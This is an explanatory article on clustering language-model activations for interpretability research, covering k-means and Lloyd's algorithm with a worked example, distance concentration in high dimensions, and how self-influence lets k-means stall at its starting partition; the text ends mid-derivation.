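# Clustering model activations in high dimensions: meaningful groups or arbitrary partitions

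## What does clustering a model's activations involve?

Clustering means sorting unlabelled data into groups of similar items. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks work internally, apply it to activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes an input. They record a model's activations for many inputs, cluster them, and interpret each cluster as a concept the model has learned. In an older approach, researchers choose a property in advance, such as part of speech, and test whether a network represents it. Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, objected that such tests miss any concept researchers don't think to look for. They clustered the activations of BERT, an early language model, to see which groupings would emerge without a preset list of concepts.

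An activation is the vector of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one input or token (a token is a word or a piece of one). If the layer outputs 768 numbers, each activation is a point in a space of 768 dimensions. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (Specht, Krey and colleagues, 2026) examines models from the small GPT-2 to the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, which produce between 768 and 5,120 numbers per token at each layer. Clustering assumes that inputs that share features activate a layer in similar ways, so their activations lie close together. *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)* (Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski, 2022) states this assumption for image networks. Clustering alone does not show whether a given cluster corresponds to a concept, meaning a property of inputs that people can name and that the network may represent.

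### From a layer to a named cluster

The analyst first chooses a layer, because the same token has a different activation at each one, then runs text or images through the network, records that layer's output, and usually filters the data. Dalvi and colleagues started with 250,000 news sentences, about five million tokens, and kept roughly 210,000 tokens after dropping function words, words that occurred only once, and anything that occurred more than ten times. Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models*, took 30,000 code snippets and discarded tokens with more than 15,000 occurrences, since brackets and semicolons otherwise form huge, uninformative clusters. Many analysts also rescale the data. Specht and colleagues scale every activation to the same length, while Bäuerle and colleagues divide each unit by its largest absolute value so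 that units with a wide range do not dominate the distances.

The next choice is K, the number of clusters. Researchers often run the clustering for many values of K, plot the remaining error, and look for a bend, or "elbow", in the curve. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) used this method to choose K = 1,000 for single tokens and K = 50 for vectors that stand for a whole input. Sharma and colleagues saw no clear bend and settled on 350 by trial. Dalvi and colleagues also found the elbow unreliable, and chose 1,000 because it avoided both clusters of more than a thousand tokens and a large number of clusters with fewer than five distinct words. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, used three values, 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000, on samples of four million activations from the language models Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. The number of clusters in such a study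 is therefore mostly a setting, not a count of the concepts in the network.

After the algorithm has run, a person or a language model reads the members of each cluster and names it. The name can be wrong if they don't see the members in context. When Sharma and colleagues first asked a language model to label clusters from lists of tokens alone, it called "<" an opening bracket where the code used it as a type constraint. Dalvi and colleagues showed three annotators the sentences around each word and asked whether the cluster was meaningful before asking for a label. Shafran and colleagues had a language model label each region from 25 typical contexts. The model and the human annotators could answer "no pattern", but neither did so often. The regions may have been coherent, or readers who look for a theme in 25 snippets may tend to find one. The labels alone are not enough to tell which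 explanation is right.

### Lloyd's algorithm on six points

The most common way to form the clusters is k-means. A partition assigns every sample to exactly one cluster, and the centroid of a cluster is the mean of its samples. K-means looks for the partition with the smallest value of

J = Σₖ Σ_{i in cluster k} ‖xᵢ − μₖ‖²,

where xᵢ is a sample and μₖ the centroid of cluster k. This sum of squared distances is the k-means objective. Finding the exact minimum is NP-hard even for two clusters, so in practice people use a shortcut, Lloyd's algorithm, which alternates two steps. The assignment step puts every sample into the cluster with the nearest centroid. The averaging step recomputes each centroid as the mean of the samples now in its cluster. The algorithm stops when an assignment step changes nothing.

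Six points in the plane illustrate the algorithm: A = (0, 0), B = (0, 2), C = (2, 0), D = (2, 2), E = (7, 0) and F = (7, 2). The first four form a square on the left, and the last two form a pair on the right. Here K = 2, and the starting centroids are A and C. The last column gives the sum of squared distances from each point to its cluster's current centroid.

| Step | Centroids | Clusters | Objective |
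|---|---|---|---|
| Assign | (0, 0) and (2, 0) | A B / C D E F | 62 |
| Average | (0, 1) and (4.5, 1) | A B / C D E F | 31 |
| Assign | (0, 1) and (4.5, 1) | A B C D / E F | 26.5 |
| Average | (1, 1) and (7, 1) | A B C D / E F | 10 |
| Assign | (1, 1) and (7, 1) | no change | 10 |

In the second assignment, C and D move to the left cluster because they lie at squared distance 5 from the left centroid and 7.25 from the right one.

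The objective fell or stayed level at every step, as it always does. The assignment step can't raise it because a sample moves only to a nearer centroid. The averaging step can't raise it either, by a standard identity that Arthur and Vassilvitskii use in *k-means++*: if a cluster of m samples has mean c, then the summed squared distance to any other point z exceeds the summed squared distance to c by exactly m‖c − z‖². For the cluster C D E F, the sum is 58 around the old centroid (2, 0) and 29 around the mean (4.5, 1), and the difference of 29 equals 4 × 7.25. Since the objective never rises, the algorithm never returns to a partition it has left (given a consistent rule for ties). There are at most Kⁿ ways to assign n samples, so the run must end at a fixed point, a partition that the algorithm leaves unchanged.

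A fixed point need not be the best partition. If the run on the same six points starts from A and B instead, each sample joins the starting centroid at its own height, so the clusters are the bottom row A C E and the top row B D F. The new centroids are (3, 0) and (3, 2). Each sample is still nearest to the centroid of its own row, so the run stops with an objective of 52, while the best partition has an objective of 10. Moving E and F further to the right leaves the two rows a fixed point and increases their objective without limit, while the best partition's objective stays at 10. Arthur and Vassilvitskii point out that on some datasets even the usual random start leads to arbitrarily bad results with high probability.

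### Choosing a start

The outcome depends on the starting point, so analysts have several ways to choose one. In a random partition, they split the samples at random, often into clusters of equal size, and compute each cluster's centroid. Each centroid averages a random mix of samples, so the centroids start close together near the overall mean. In the example, the random split into A D E and B C F has centroids (3, 0.67) and (3, 1.33), and the next assignment produces the two bad rows.

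The older standard is to pick K random samples as the starting centroids, as in both runs above. K-means++ draws only the first centroid uniformly from the samples. It draws each later one with probability proportional to the squared distance between a sample and the nearest centroid already chosen. If A is drawn first, the squared distances of the other five points are 4, 4, 8, 49 and 53, which add up to 118. K-means++ then picks B, which leads to the two rows, with a probability of about 3%, compared with 20% for a uniform draw, and it picks E or F 86% of the time. Arthur and Vassilvitskii proved that the expected objective is at most 8(ln K + 2) times the best possible one. For K = 1,000 that is a factor of about 71, so the theorem limits how bad the result can be on average but does not guarantee a good partition.

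As a further precaution, the analyst can run the clustering several times from different starting points and keep the result with the lowest objective value. The *Clustering* manual page for scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, describes such repeated runs as common practice.

On real activations, the choice of starting centres can still affect the result after long training. Shafran and colleagues used k-means centroids as the starting centres of a richer model, in which every region also has its own directions of variation, and trained that model by gradient descent. They compared three starts under identical settings. After at least 26,000 steps, the average distance between learned centres was 144 when training started from random samples, 108 from k-means centroids and 72 from purely random positions. K-means centroids led to a better fit than random samples, and training from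 purely random positions often converged to poor solutions. The result of gradient descent therefore depended on the starting point, as it does with Lloyd's algorithm.

The main alternative for activations is agglomerative clustering, which starts with every sample as its own cluster and repeatedly merges two clusters. It usually follows Ward's rule, which picks the pair whose merger raises the k-means objective least. The method needs no starting partition, but it returns K clusters whether or not the data contain groups. It also needs a lot of memory. Dalvi and colleagues put the requirement at about 400 gigabytes for 200,000 activations, which explains much of their filtering. Some researchers use methods that don't force every token into a cluster. Specht and colleagues compress the activations to 50 dimensions and then apply a density-based method that leaves tokens in sparse regions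 unclustered, typically more than half of all tokens.

### Testing on groups that are known in advance

Nobody has a list of the true groups in a language model's activations. To find out whether an algorithm can recover groups at all, researchers generate data in which they planted the groups themselves. The standard choice is the Gaussian mixture, in which each sample is a group mean plus Gaussian noise:

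xᵢ = μ_{g(i)} + ξᵢ,

where g(i) is the group of sample i. In the version of Lederman, Silva-Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *The Catastrophic Failure of the k-Means Algorithm in High Dimensions*, each coordinate of a group mean is a random draw with variance τ², and each coordinate of the noise ξᵢ is a random draw with variance σ². So τ² sets how far apart the groups lie and σ² how widely samples scatter around their group mean.

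In d dimensions, the expected squared distance between two group means is 2τ²d, and the expected squared distance from a sample to its own group mean is σ²d. With d = 1,000, τ² = 1 and σ² = 10, these are 2,000 and 10,000, so a typical sample is much further from its own group mean than the two means are from each other. Someone who knew the direction from one mean to the other could still sort the samples almost without error, because the noise is spread over all 1,000 dimensions and little of it falls along that direction. Along it, the means are about 45 apart and the noise has a standard deviation of about 3.

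The model is deliberately simple. Its noise is equally strong in every direction and independent between coordinates, which may not be true of real activations.

With the true groups known, the analyst can score a result by normalized mutual information, or NMI. Let p(a, b) be the share of samples that lie in cluster a of one partition and in cluster b of the other, and let p(a) and p(b) be the shares of the two clusters taken separately. The mutual information is

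I = Σ p(a, b) log [ p(a, b) / ( p(a) p(b) ) ],

summed over all pairs of clusters that share samples. Dividing it by the average entropy of the two partitions (entropy measures how evenly a partition spreads its samples) puts the score between 0 and 1. Identical partitions score 1 whatever the numbering of their clusters.

If the square and the pair are the true groups of the six points, the successful run ends with an NMI of 1. Its intermediate partition, A B / C D E F, scores 0.27. The partition into two rows scores exactly 0, because each row holds two points of the square and one of the pair, so knowing a point's row gives no information about its group. In larger datasets, a random partition usually scores a little above 0 by chance, and scores higher when the clusters are small.

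### Three outcomes behind the same list of clusters

A finished run always looks the same from outside: K clusters, each with members and a centroid. Quite different things can lie behind it.

If the run has recovered real groups, the activations form separate clumps, as the square and the pair do, and the borders between clusters pass through nearly empty space. A good algorithm then finds much the same partition from many different starting points.

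The activations may also vary continuously, in which case the algorithm cuts them into cells. For example, when Lloyd's algorithm clusters the twelve numbers on a clock face with K = 4, it can stop at 12-1-2, 3-4-5, 6-7-8 and 9-10-11, but shifting every border by one or two hours gives an equally good partition. The cells are still useful because each one groups neighbouring numbers and its centroid describes them fairly well, but the borders and the number of cells carry no information about the clock.

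In the remaining case, the partition depends only on where the algorithm started. This happens in the six-point example when the algorithm returns the two rows, even though the data contains real groups. In two dimensions, this requires an unlucky start. But Lederman and colleagues proved that with strong noise, very many dimensions and few samples, nearly every partition is a fixed point of Lloyd's algorithm, even where other methods recover the groups easily.

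Such a partition can look sensible. If the starting centroids were random samples and the algorithm then made no progress, each cluster contains the samples nearest to one arbitrary sample, and nearest neighbours often share a topic. A reader will find a theme and name it. The name may fit the cluster's members, but another random start would have produced other clusters and other names. A claim such as "the model separates percentages from sums of money" describes the model if the algorithm has recovered real groups, but if the clusters are arbitrary cells, the claim partly reflects the choice of K. A report that a model "has" 350 concepts, or that a concept splits in two at a later layer, may then reflect only where the algorithm placed the borders between cells.

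Many methods treat a cluster's centroid as a concept. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* uses k-means centroids directly as concept vectors, and *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026) defines a concept as the average of the activations assigned to one code, together with their tokens. Whether clusters are meaningful matters more when people use them to change what a model does. Shafran and colleagues steer a model by replacing an activation x with (1 − α)x + αμ, which moves it a fraction α of the way towards a centroid μ. One baseline in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) removes a concept by deleting the component of an activation that lies along the centroid of an agglomerative cluster.

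If the cluster is a recovered group, its centroid is a good estimate of the group mean, because averaging c samples divides the noise variance by c. With σ² = 10 and 20 samples per cluster, the remaining variance is 0.5 per coordinate, half the variance of the group means. If the partition only reflects a random split, each centroid mixes all the groups and lies near the overall mean. In the six-point example, the row centroids are at (3, 0) and (3, 2), in a gap with no samples, and steering towards either one pulls a point out of its group without moving it into another. Cells are less of a problem because their centroids lie among real samples, so steering towards one can work well, but a broad concept may extend over several cells. Shafran and colleagues found emotions spread over neighbouring regions, with happiness in one and surprise in another. Deleting only one of those centroids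 would leave much of the concept of emotion in place.

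## Do distances stop being informative in high dimensions?

K-means and Ward's rule group samples by distance alone, and distances can still distinguish groups in high dimensions. A common objection to using these methods on activations is that all points in high dimensions lie about equally far apart, which is true when their coordinates vary independently. But the difference between distances across groups and distances within a group can be a small fraction of a typical distance and still exceed the random variation in distances.

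### Why random points end up equally far apart

Take two samples from the same group of a Gaussian mixture, with independent noise of variance σ² in each of d coordinates. In any one coordinate they differ by the difference of two noise values, which is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2σ². The square of such a variable has mean 2σ² and variance 8σ⁴. The squared distance is the sum of these squares, and since the coordinates are independent, both means and variances add up:

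mean = 2dσ², standard deviation = σ²√(8d), relative spread = σ²√(8d) / (2dσ²) = √(2/d).

The relative spread is 100% at d = 2, about 14% at d = 100 and about 2.2% at d = 4,096. This effect is called distance concentration. As the dimension grows, the differences among distances between random points become small relative to the distances themselves.

The unsquared distance averages about σ√(2d), and its standard deviation stays close to σ however large d becomes, so distances do not bunch together in absolute terms. With σ = 1, two random points in 4,096 dimensions are about 90.5 apart on average, with a standard deviation of about 1. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, illustrate this with 10,000 distances between Gaussian points. In 300 dimensions, most distances are around 25 and none is below 20.

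If the number of samples stays fixed while the dimension grows, the points approach a regular simplex, a shape whose vertices are all equally far apart (an equilateral triangle for three points, a regular tetrahedron for four). Hall, Marron and Neeman proved this in 2005, and *The Remarkable Simplicity of Very High Dimensional Data* (2008) recounts it along with a version for two classes of data. In that version, each class forms its own simplex, so the classes remain distinguishable even though the points within each are equidistant.

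### Relative contrast and the nearest neighbour

Relative contrast measures how much a query point's nearest and farthest neighbours differ:

relative contrast = (D_max − D_min) / D_min,

where D_min and D_max are the distances from the query to the nearest and the farthest data point. A value of 1 means that the farthest point is twice as far away as the nearest.

Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues proved the classic result on relative contrast in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?* (1999). They consider a fixed number of data points, drawn independently from one distribution, and a query drawn independently of them. Let D be the distance from the query to a random data point, let D_min and D_max be the distances from the query to the nearest and farthest data points, and let p be any positive constant. If the variance of Dᵖ / E[Dᵖ] goes to 0 as the dimension grows, then for every ε >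 0 the probability that D_max ≤ (1 + ε) D_min goes to 1. Relative contrast, (D_max − D_min) / D_min, therefore goes to 0 in probability.

When the variance tends to 0, each distance divided by its typical size tends to 1. Since there are only n distances, the smallest and largest scaled distances also tend to 1, and so does their ratio. Gaussian noise meets the condition because the variance is 2/d for p = 2.

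The fixed n matters because a larger dataset has more extreme distances. *On the Difficulty of Nearest Neighbor Search* (He, Kumar and Chang, 2012) defines contrast as the mean distance divided by the nearest distance. It found that this ratio rises with the number of points, but only very slowly in high dimensions. With Gaussian noise at d = 4,096, the relative contrast is about 6% for a thousand points and about 10% for a million.

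The condition can hold even when coordinates are correlated or unequally noisy. Beyer and colleagues give two examples that meet it. In the first, every coordinate is correlated with every other. In the second, coordinate i has variance 1/i, so later coordinates hardly vary. The second example converges slowly. At d = 4,096, its relative spread is still about 20%, the same as for 48 equally noisy coordinates (its effective dimension). The condition fails when all coordinates are copies of one another, because the points then lie on a line and adding dimensions does not change the relative spread.

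In practice, this makes nearest-neighbour queries unstable. Beyer and colleagues call a query unstable for a given ε if most data points lie within (1 + ε) times the distance to the nearest one. A small measurement error could then change which point is nearest. In their simulation with a million uniformly distributed points, the farthest point was about ten million times as far away as the nearest in one dimension, but only four times as far in 20 dimensions. They also tested about 13,500 images, each described by 64 numbers. For 15% of the queries, at least half of the images lay within three times the distance to the nearest image.

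Their paper also describes the main exception. If the data form tight clusters and the query falls inside one, the points in that cluster are clearly closer to the query than the rest. The sensible answer is then the whole cluster, since choosing a single nearest point within it soon becomes arbitrary. Clustering needs only this coarser distinction between a sample's own group and the others.

### Why groups can survive concentration

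Suppose now that the two samples come from different groups. Their squared distance has the same contribution from noise, plus the squared distance between the two group means. If each coordinate of a group mean has variance τ², the extra term is 2dτ² on average. It grows in proportion to d, while the standard deviation of the squared distance grows only with √d. Measured in standard deviations, the gap between groups is therefore

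2dτ² / (σ²√(8d)) = (τ²/σ²) √(d/2).

The table takes σ² = 1 and τ² = 0.05, so the group means vary one twentieth as much as the noise.

| Dimensions | Mean squared distance within a group | Standard deviation | Extra squared distance between groups | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 200 | 28 | 10 | 0.35 |
| 768 | 1,536 | 78 | 77 | 0.98 |
| 4,096 | 8,192 | 181 | 410 | 2.3 |

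The extra dimensions make the groups easier to tell apart. The groups can't be seen in two dimensions, but at d = 4,096 two points from different groups are typically about 2.3 standard deviations farther apart than two points from the same group, although the distance is only 2.5% longer (92.7 instead of 90.5).

If the number of groups stays fixed, this mixture does not meet the condition of Beyer and colleagues' theorem. A random data point then has a constant chance of belonging to the query's group, so the relative variance of the distances does not vanish. If the query's group has other members in the data, relative contrast levels off at √(1 + τ²/σ²) − 1, or about 2.5% in the example. An analyst who looked only at that number would probably give up on the data.

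The calculation assumes that every coordinate adds some signal. If the group means differ in only 100 of the 4,096 coordinates, the extra squared distance falls from 410 to 10, but all 4,096 coordinates still contribute noise, so the gap shrinks to about 0.06 standard deviations. Correlated noise also narrows the gap, because the random variation averages out less.

### How fast the signal has to grow

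In the example, the signal grows as fast as the dimension. Vandaele, Kang and colleagues (2022) asked in *The Curse Revisited* how much slower it can grow before distances stop identifying the true neighbours. They treat each observed point as a true position plus noise, and call distances meaningful if the observed points have the same neighbours as the true positions. In a clustering problem, a sample's true position is its group mean.

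Their main theorem concerns a query x and two candidates y and z, where y is truly closer. It gives the probability that the observed y is also closer to the observed x, for large d and under mild conditions: the noise is independent, symmetric and not too heavy-tailed, and no single coordinate dominates the true differences. If the noise is Gaussian and y has the same true position as x, the probability is approximately Φ(ζ), with

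ζ = g / √(12dσ⁴ + 8σ²g),

where g is the true squared distance from x to z, and Φ(ζ) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below ζ. The factor is 12, not the 16 that two independent pairs would give, because both distances involve the same noisy query. In the example, g = 410 and d = 4,096, so ζ is about 1.8. A sample is then closer to a random member of its own group than to a random member of another group 96% of the time.

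The theorem implies two growth rates, provided that the true difference in any one coordinate stays bounded. Let the signal be the difference between the true squared distances from x to z and from x to y.

- If the signal grows more slowly than √d, the probability tends to 1/2, and the choice of neighbour becomes a coin flip.
- If it grows faster than √d, the probability tends to 1.

The true distances must therefore grow at least as fast as d^(1/4). The distance between two noise vectors grows as d^(1/2), so noise can make up nearly all of the observed distance while the order of the neighbours remains correct. The strength of the noise does not matter as d goes to infinity, but it does at any fixed d.

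Vandaele and colleagues tested this with 5,000 random draws of noise, giving x and y the same true position and letting z differ from them by k^(−1/α) in coordinate k. The true squared distance to z then grows as d^(1 − 2/α), which equals √d at α = 4. Relative contrast went to 0 for every finite α they tried, from 2 to 6. But as d grew, the nearest neighbour in the noisy data became more likely to be the true one for α above 4, and became random for α below 4. Vanishing relative contrast is therefore not enough to tell whether a dataset's nearest neighbours are reliable.

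Just above the threshold, extra dimensions help little. With α = 5, ζ grows roughly as d^0.1, so a hundredfold increase in dimension raises it by a factor of only 1.6. A single network layer has a fixed d, so the growth rate of ζ can't be observed. The value of ζ matters there, but an analyst can't compute it without knowing the true groups. Vandaele and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions are hard to check in practice, and that irrelevant features, whose number is usually unknown, make neighbours uninformative.

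### From single pairs to whole groups

Even with a 96% success rate for one comparison, a sample's nearest point can often come from the wrong group when the dataset has many points from other groups and few from its own. Suppose a sample in the 4,096-dimensional example has one other point from its group in the dataset and a thousand from other groups. The point from its own group is the nearest only about one time in four, because some of the thousand will be unusually close by chance. If there are 19 other points from its group instead, one of them is the nearest more than nine times in ten.

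Average distances are more reliable still. When a sample's mean squared distance to its 19 fellow members is compared with its mean squared distance to 19 members of another group, the expected difference is again 410, but the standard deviation of that difference is only about 66. The two averages are therefore about six standard deviations apart. This comparison requires a list of each group's members, which the analyst lacks at the start. Lloyd's algorithm instead compares samples with the centroids of its current clusters. Each sample pulls its own cluster's centroid towards itself, and this effect can outweigh the differences between groups.

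For clustering, Vandaele and colleagues consider it sufficient that the signal grows faster than √d for every combination of two samples from one group and a third from another. They tested this with spectral clustering, which compresses a table of pairwise similarities into a few dimensions and clusters the result. The data were 25 points from each of two well-separated balls in up to 10,000 dimensions, plus Gaussian noise. Without the noise, the method recovered both groups perfectly. With the noise, it still recovered them perfectly at α = 5 and did well with some errors at α = 4, but at α = 3 the groups became more meaningless as the dimension increased.

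Reducing the dimension first, as Specht and colleagues do before they cluster activations, does not reliably solve the problem. Vandaele and colleagues placed 25 points on a line, added noise and tested whether six reduction methods could recover the points' order. The methods included principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions of greatest variance, and UMAP, which is designed to preserve neighbourhoods. Five of the methods improved with dimension above the √d threshold and deteriorated below it. The sixth, an autoencoder, had trouble converging in high dimensions. With 100 points instead of 25, PCA performed better and failed only at a higher dimension, while UMAP did worse. The √d threshold applies to comparisons between individual points, so a method that combines information from many samples may be able to find weaker signals.

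### Do real embeddings behave like independent coordinates?

An embedding is a vector that represents a text or another input. It usually comes from a neural network, so many embeddings are activations. Lopez Fune (June 2026) measured how concentration affects searches for similar vectors in *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces*. The study used 500 points in 2 to 10,000 dimensions, from seven distributions including Gaussian, heavy-tailed and sparse ones. For each dimension, Lopez Fune computed the relative spread of distances, the relative contrast and the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors). Lopez Fune also checked how often a small disturbance changed the nearest neighbour.

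Once each coordinate had mean 0 and variance 1, the relative spread of distances fell as 1/√d for all seven distributions, as derived above. As d increased, relative contrast fell sharply and small disturbances changed the nearest neighbour more often. Beyond about 100 dimensions, the cosine similarities were almost the same for all distributions.

Despite the study's title, Lopez Fune used only synthetic data, to isolate the effect of dimension, and notes that the structure of real embeddings may strengthen or weaken that effect. The experiments therefore confirm what happens when coordinates are independent, but they don't show that activations resemble such data. *How high is 'high'?* (2025) argues that independent coordinates can't represent real data well, because data in which all points are nearly equidistant can't have the low-dimensional structure that many researchers expect to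 find.

Nielsen and colleagues measured distances between real activations. They ran three sets of 50,000 short passages through five language models with roughly 7 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama-3-8B and Pythia-6.9B, and took the last layer's activation at the final token. The distances between passages did concentrate, in that none came close to zero, but less tightly than in the Gaussian illustration. For Pythia on text from books, every distance was above 15 and only two were below 20.

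Nielsen and colleagues also found hubs, points that are among the nearest neighbours of many others. When distances concentrate, a point that is slightly closer than the rest to the overall mean is also slightly closer to almost every other point. They counted a passage as a hub if it was among the ten nearest neighbours of at least 100 others, and the hubs they inspected were not similar in meaning to their neighbours. In clustering, a hub chosen as a starting centroid would attract many unrelated passages in the first assignment step.

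Distances between the output-layer vectors that represent vocabulary items concentrated in Pythia and OPT, but in Llama, Mistral and OLMo some were almost zero. Hubs appeared in all five models, and most were junk tokens such as long runs of spaces. Having thousands of dimensions therefore does not always make distances concentrate, and a vector's nearest neighbours can still be poor matches when distances do not concentrate.

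Embeddings made for search show much more contrast. In *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality*, Lakshman, Munyampirwa and colleagues (2025) examined ColBERT, a search model that represents a text by a set of vectors. Even for the lowest-contrast query vector in each of five datasets, the farthest vector was 1.9 to 2.6 times as far away as the nearest. They give ColBERT's dimension as 768, and with that many independent Gaussian coordinates the ratio would be about 1.2 even among a million points. Part of the difference may come from near-exact matches, since a query and a document often share words, and part from training the model to place relevant texts close together. A general language model isn't trained this way, so the ColBERT result does not carry over directly to its activations.

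A more general explanation is that correlation between coordinates slows concentration, as He and colleagues point out. They measured four sets of image features with 128 to 10,000 dimensions. In each set, between 22 and 71 directions held 85% of the variance, and the mean distance was 1.7 to 4.8 times the nearest. Estimates of intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to describe where the data lie, are similarly low for language models. Lakshman and colleagues cite values of 20 to 60 for transformer embeddings during training. *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings* (2026) cites estimates for the table of token vectors that rise from 25 in the smallest Pythia model considered to 122 in the largest, though hubs can inflate such figures. Full concentration would reduce nearest-neighbour classifiers to guessing, and *Breaking the curse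 of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (Ting, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) mentions low intrinsic dimension as a possible reason why they still work in high dimensions.

A low intrinsic dimension does not by itself keep distances informative. Lakshman and colleagues found that 32 independent coordinates are already enough to reduce the accuracy of two popular search methods that avoid comparing a query with every point. They tested both on a million independent Gaussian vectors and on a million vectors that formed five distinct clusters. As the dimension rose, the methods missed more of the true nearest neighbours among the independent vectors but kept their accuracy on the clustered ones.

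## Why can Lloyd's algorithm stop at its starting partition?

Each sample pulls its own cluster's centroid towards itself, so it is closer to that centroid than it would be if the centroid were computed without it. If the noise is strong, the dimension is high and the clusters are small, this can keep every sample in its starting cluster, and the algorithm returns the partition it started with.

Silva-Sánchez and Lederman proved this for two groups in *An Observation on Lloyd's k-Means Algorithm in High Dimensions* (2025). They came to the problem from cryo-electron microscopy, where researchers sort and average very noisy images of molecules. They found no earlier account of this mechanism, although other researchers had reported trouble with k-means in high dimensions since the 1970s. Lederman and colleagues presented a fuller version at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026 and added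 a proof that Hartigan's algorithm avoids the failure.

### How a sample pulls its own centroid

The pull is easiest to see in very small clusters. If a cluster holds one sample, its centroid is that sample, at distance zero, and the sample has no reason to leave. If it holds two, the centroid is the midpoint, so each sample is only half as far from the centroid as from its partner. For a cluster of c samples,

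x − centroid = (1 − 1/c) × (x − mean of the other c − 1 samples).

The squared distance from x to its own centroid is therefore (1 − 1/c)² times its squared distance to the mean of its fellow members. With 20 samples per cluster, the factor is 0.9025, so self-influence reduces the squared distance by almost 10%. The distance from x to the other cluster's centroid is not reduced, because x is not part of that average.

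A 10% discount hardly matters when the groups are far apart compared with the noise. But if the noise variance σ² is 30 and the variance of the group means τ² is 1, a sample's expected squared distance per coordinate is 30 to its own group mean and 32 to the other group's. These distances differ by less than 7%, which is smaller than the discount.

### The distances to the two centroids

The full calculation uses the Gaussian mixture introduced earlier, with two groups and n samples in d dimensions. Take any partition into two clusters chosen without looking at the data, and let x be a sample from group g with noise ξ. Let c be the size of x's current cluster, and let r be the share of that cluster's members, including x, that come from group g. Let c′ and r′ be the same quantities for the other cluster, and let h be the other group.

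The centroid of the current cluster averages c samples, a share r of them with mean μ_g and the rest with mean μ_h. Subtracting it from x gives

x − own centroid = (1 − r)(μ_g − μ_h) + (1 − 1/c) ξ − (1/c) × (sum of the other members' noise).

In each coordinate, μ_g − μ_h has variance 2τ², so the first term contributes 2τ²(1 − r)². The noise terms contribute (1 − 1/c)²σ² + (c − 1)σ²/c², which simplifies to (1 − 1/c)σ². For the rival centroid, x is not in the average, so its noise enters in full and the noise of c′ other samples comes on top. The variances per coordinate are therefore

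own centroid: V = 2τ²(1 − r)² + σ² − σ²/c

rival centroid: V′ = 2τ²(1 − r′)² + σ² + σ²/c′

The expected squared distances are dV and dV′. Each squared distance has a relative spread of √(2/d), as it would between random points. This spread shrinks as d grows, so in high dimensions the squared distance with the larger expected value is almost always the larger one.

The τ² terms carry the signal. They favour the cluster with more members from the sample's own group, as they should. The noise terms always favour the current cluster, whatever the groups are. Self-influence lowers V by σ²/c, because part of the sample's noise cancels against its own contribution to the centroid. The noise left in the rival centroid raises V′ by σ²/c′. The sample stays put on average if

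σ²(1/c + 1/c′) > 2τ²[(1 − r)² − (1 − r′)²].

### A single misplaced sample

The algorithm has its best chance of moving x when everything else is already right: the rival cluster contains only members of x's group, and x is the one intruder in its current cluster. Then r = 1/c and r′ = 1, and the signal difference takes its largest possible value, 2τ²(1 − 1/c)². Even so, x tends to stay if

σ² > 2τ² c′(c − 1)² / (c(c + c′)).

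For clusters of equal size this becomes

σ² > τ²(c − 1)²/c.

With n = 40, c = 20 and τ² = 1, the threshold is 19²/20 = 18.05. At that noise level, V and V′ are both 18.95. At σ² = 10 they are 11.31 and 10.5, so the rival centroid is nearer and the algorithm tends to correct the mistake. At σ² = 30 they are 30.31 and 31.5, and the misplaced sample tends to stay with the wrong group. (A remark in the 2026 paper describes the threshold the other way round, as the point where the distance to the current centroid becomes the larger one. The proof needs the rival's distance to be larger.)

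For large clusters, the threshold is close to cτ². At that point, the noise left in a centroid after averaging c samples, σ²/c, equals the variance of the group means. Silva-Sánchez and Lederman acknowledge that centroids in this regime are so noisy that one could question whether they are of any interest, even if the partition is correct. The groups, however, can still be easy to recover.

Silva-Sánchez and Lederman also analyzed the simpler case where the true group means are known. Self-influence then disappears, and at any noise level, a sample becomes less likely to be closer to the wrong mean as the dimension grows. The table compares the two cases for σ² = 30, τ² = 1 and 20 samples per cluster, using a normal approximation to the difference between the two squared distances.

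| Dimensions | Chance that a sample is nearer to the wrong true mean | Chance that Lloyd's algorithm moves a single misplaced sample |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 31% |
| 1,000 | 0.003% | 6% |
| 4,096 | practically 0 | 0.07% |

As the number of dimensions d grows, the groups become easier to tell apart, but a misassigned point also becomes less likely to be reassigned correctly. Both effects occur because averaging over more dimensions makes the distance with the smaller expected value more likely to be the smaller one in the data. For a misassigned point, this is the distance to the wrong centroid because of self-influence, the point's pull on the centroid of its current cluster.

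### Random splits get stuck at lower noise

Real runs start from a random partition rather than one with a single misplaced sample. The centroids of a random partition hardly differ in signal, so much less noise is enough to keep a sample in its current cluster. The next table gives the threshold from the inequality above for two clusters of 20 and τ² = 1. The threshold applies to a sample whose own group makes up at most half of its current cluster.

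| Members of the sample's group in its current cluster | In the rival cluster | Noise variance above which it tends to stay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 18.05 |
| 5 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 10 |
| 8 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 4 |
| 9 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 2 |
| 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 0 |

If 40 samples, 20 from each group, are split at random into two clusters of 20, the mix in each cluster is 8 to 12 or more even about 89% of the time. So for most random starts, the expected distances already favour leaving samples in their current clusters at σ² = 4, far below 18.05. If the mix is exactly even, there is no threshold, because the signal terms cancel and only self-influence remains.

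Whether such an even split really is a fixed point depends on how far the gap between the two distances exceeds its random variation. The distance laws give a simple answer. For equal clusters with an even mix, the expected gap, measured in standard deviations, is

√( d / (c(2 + τ²/σ²)) ),

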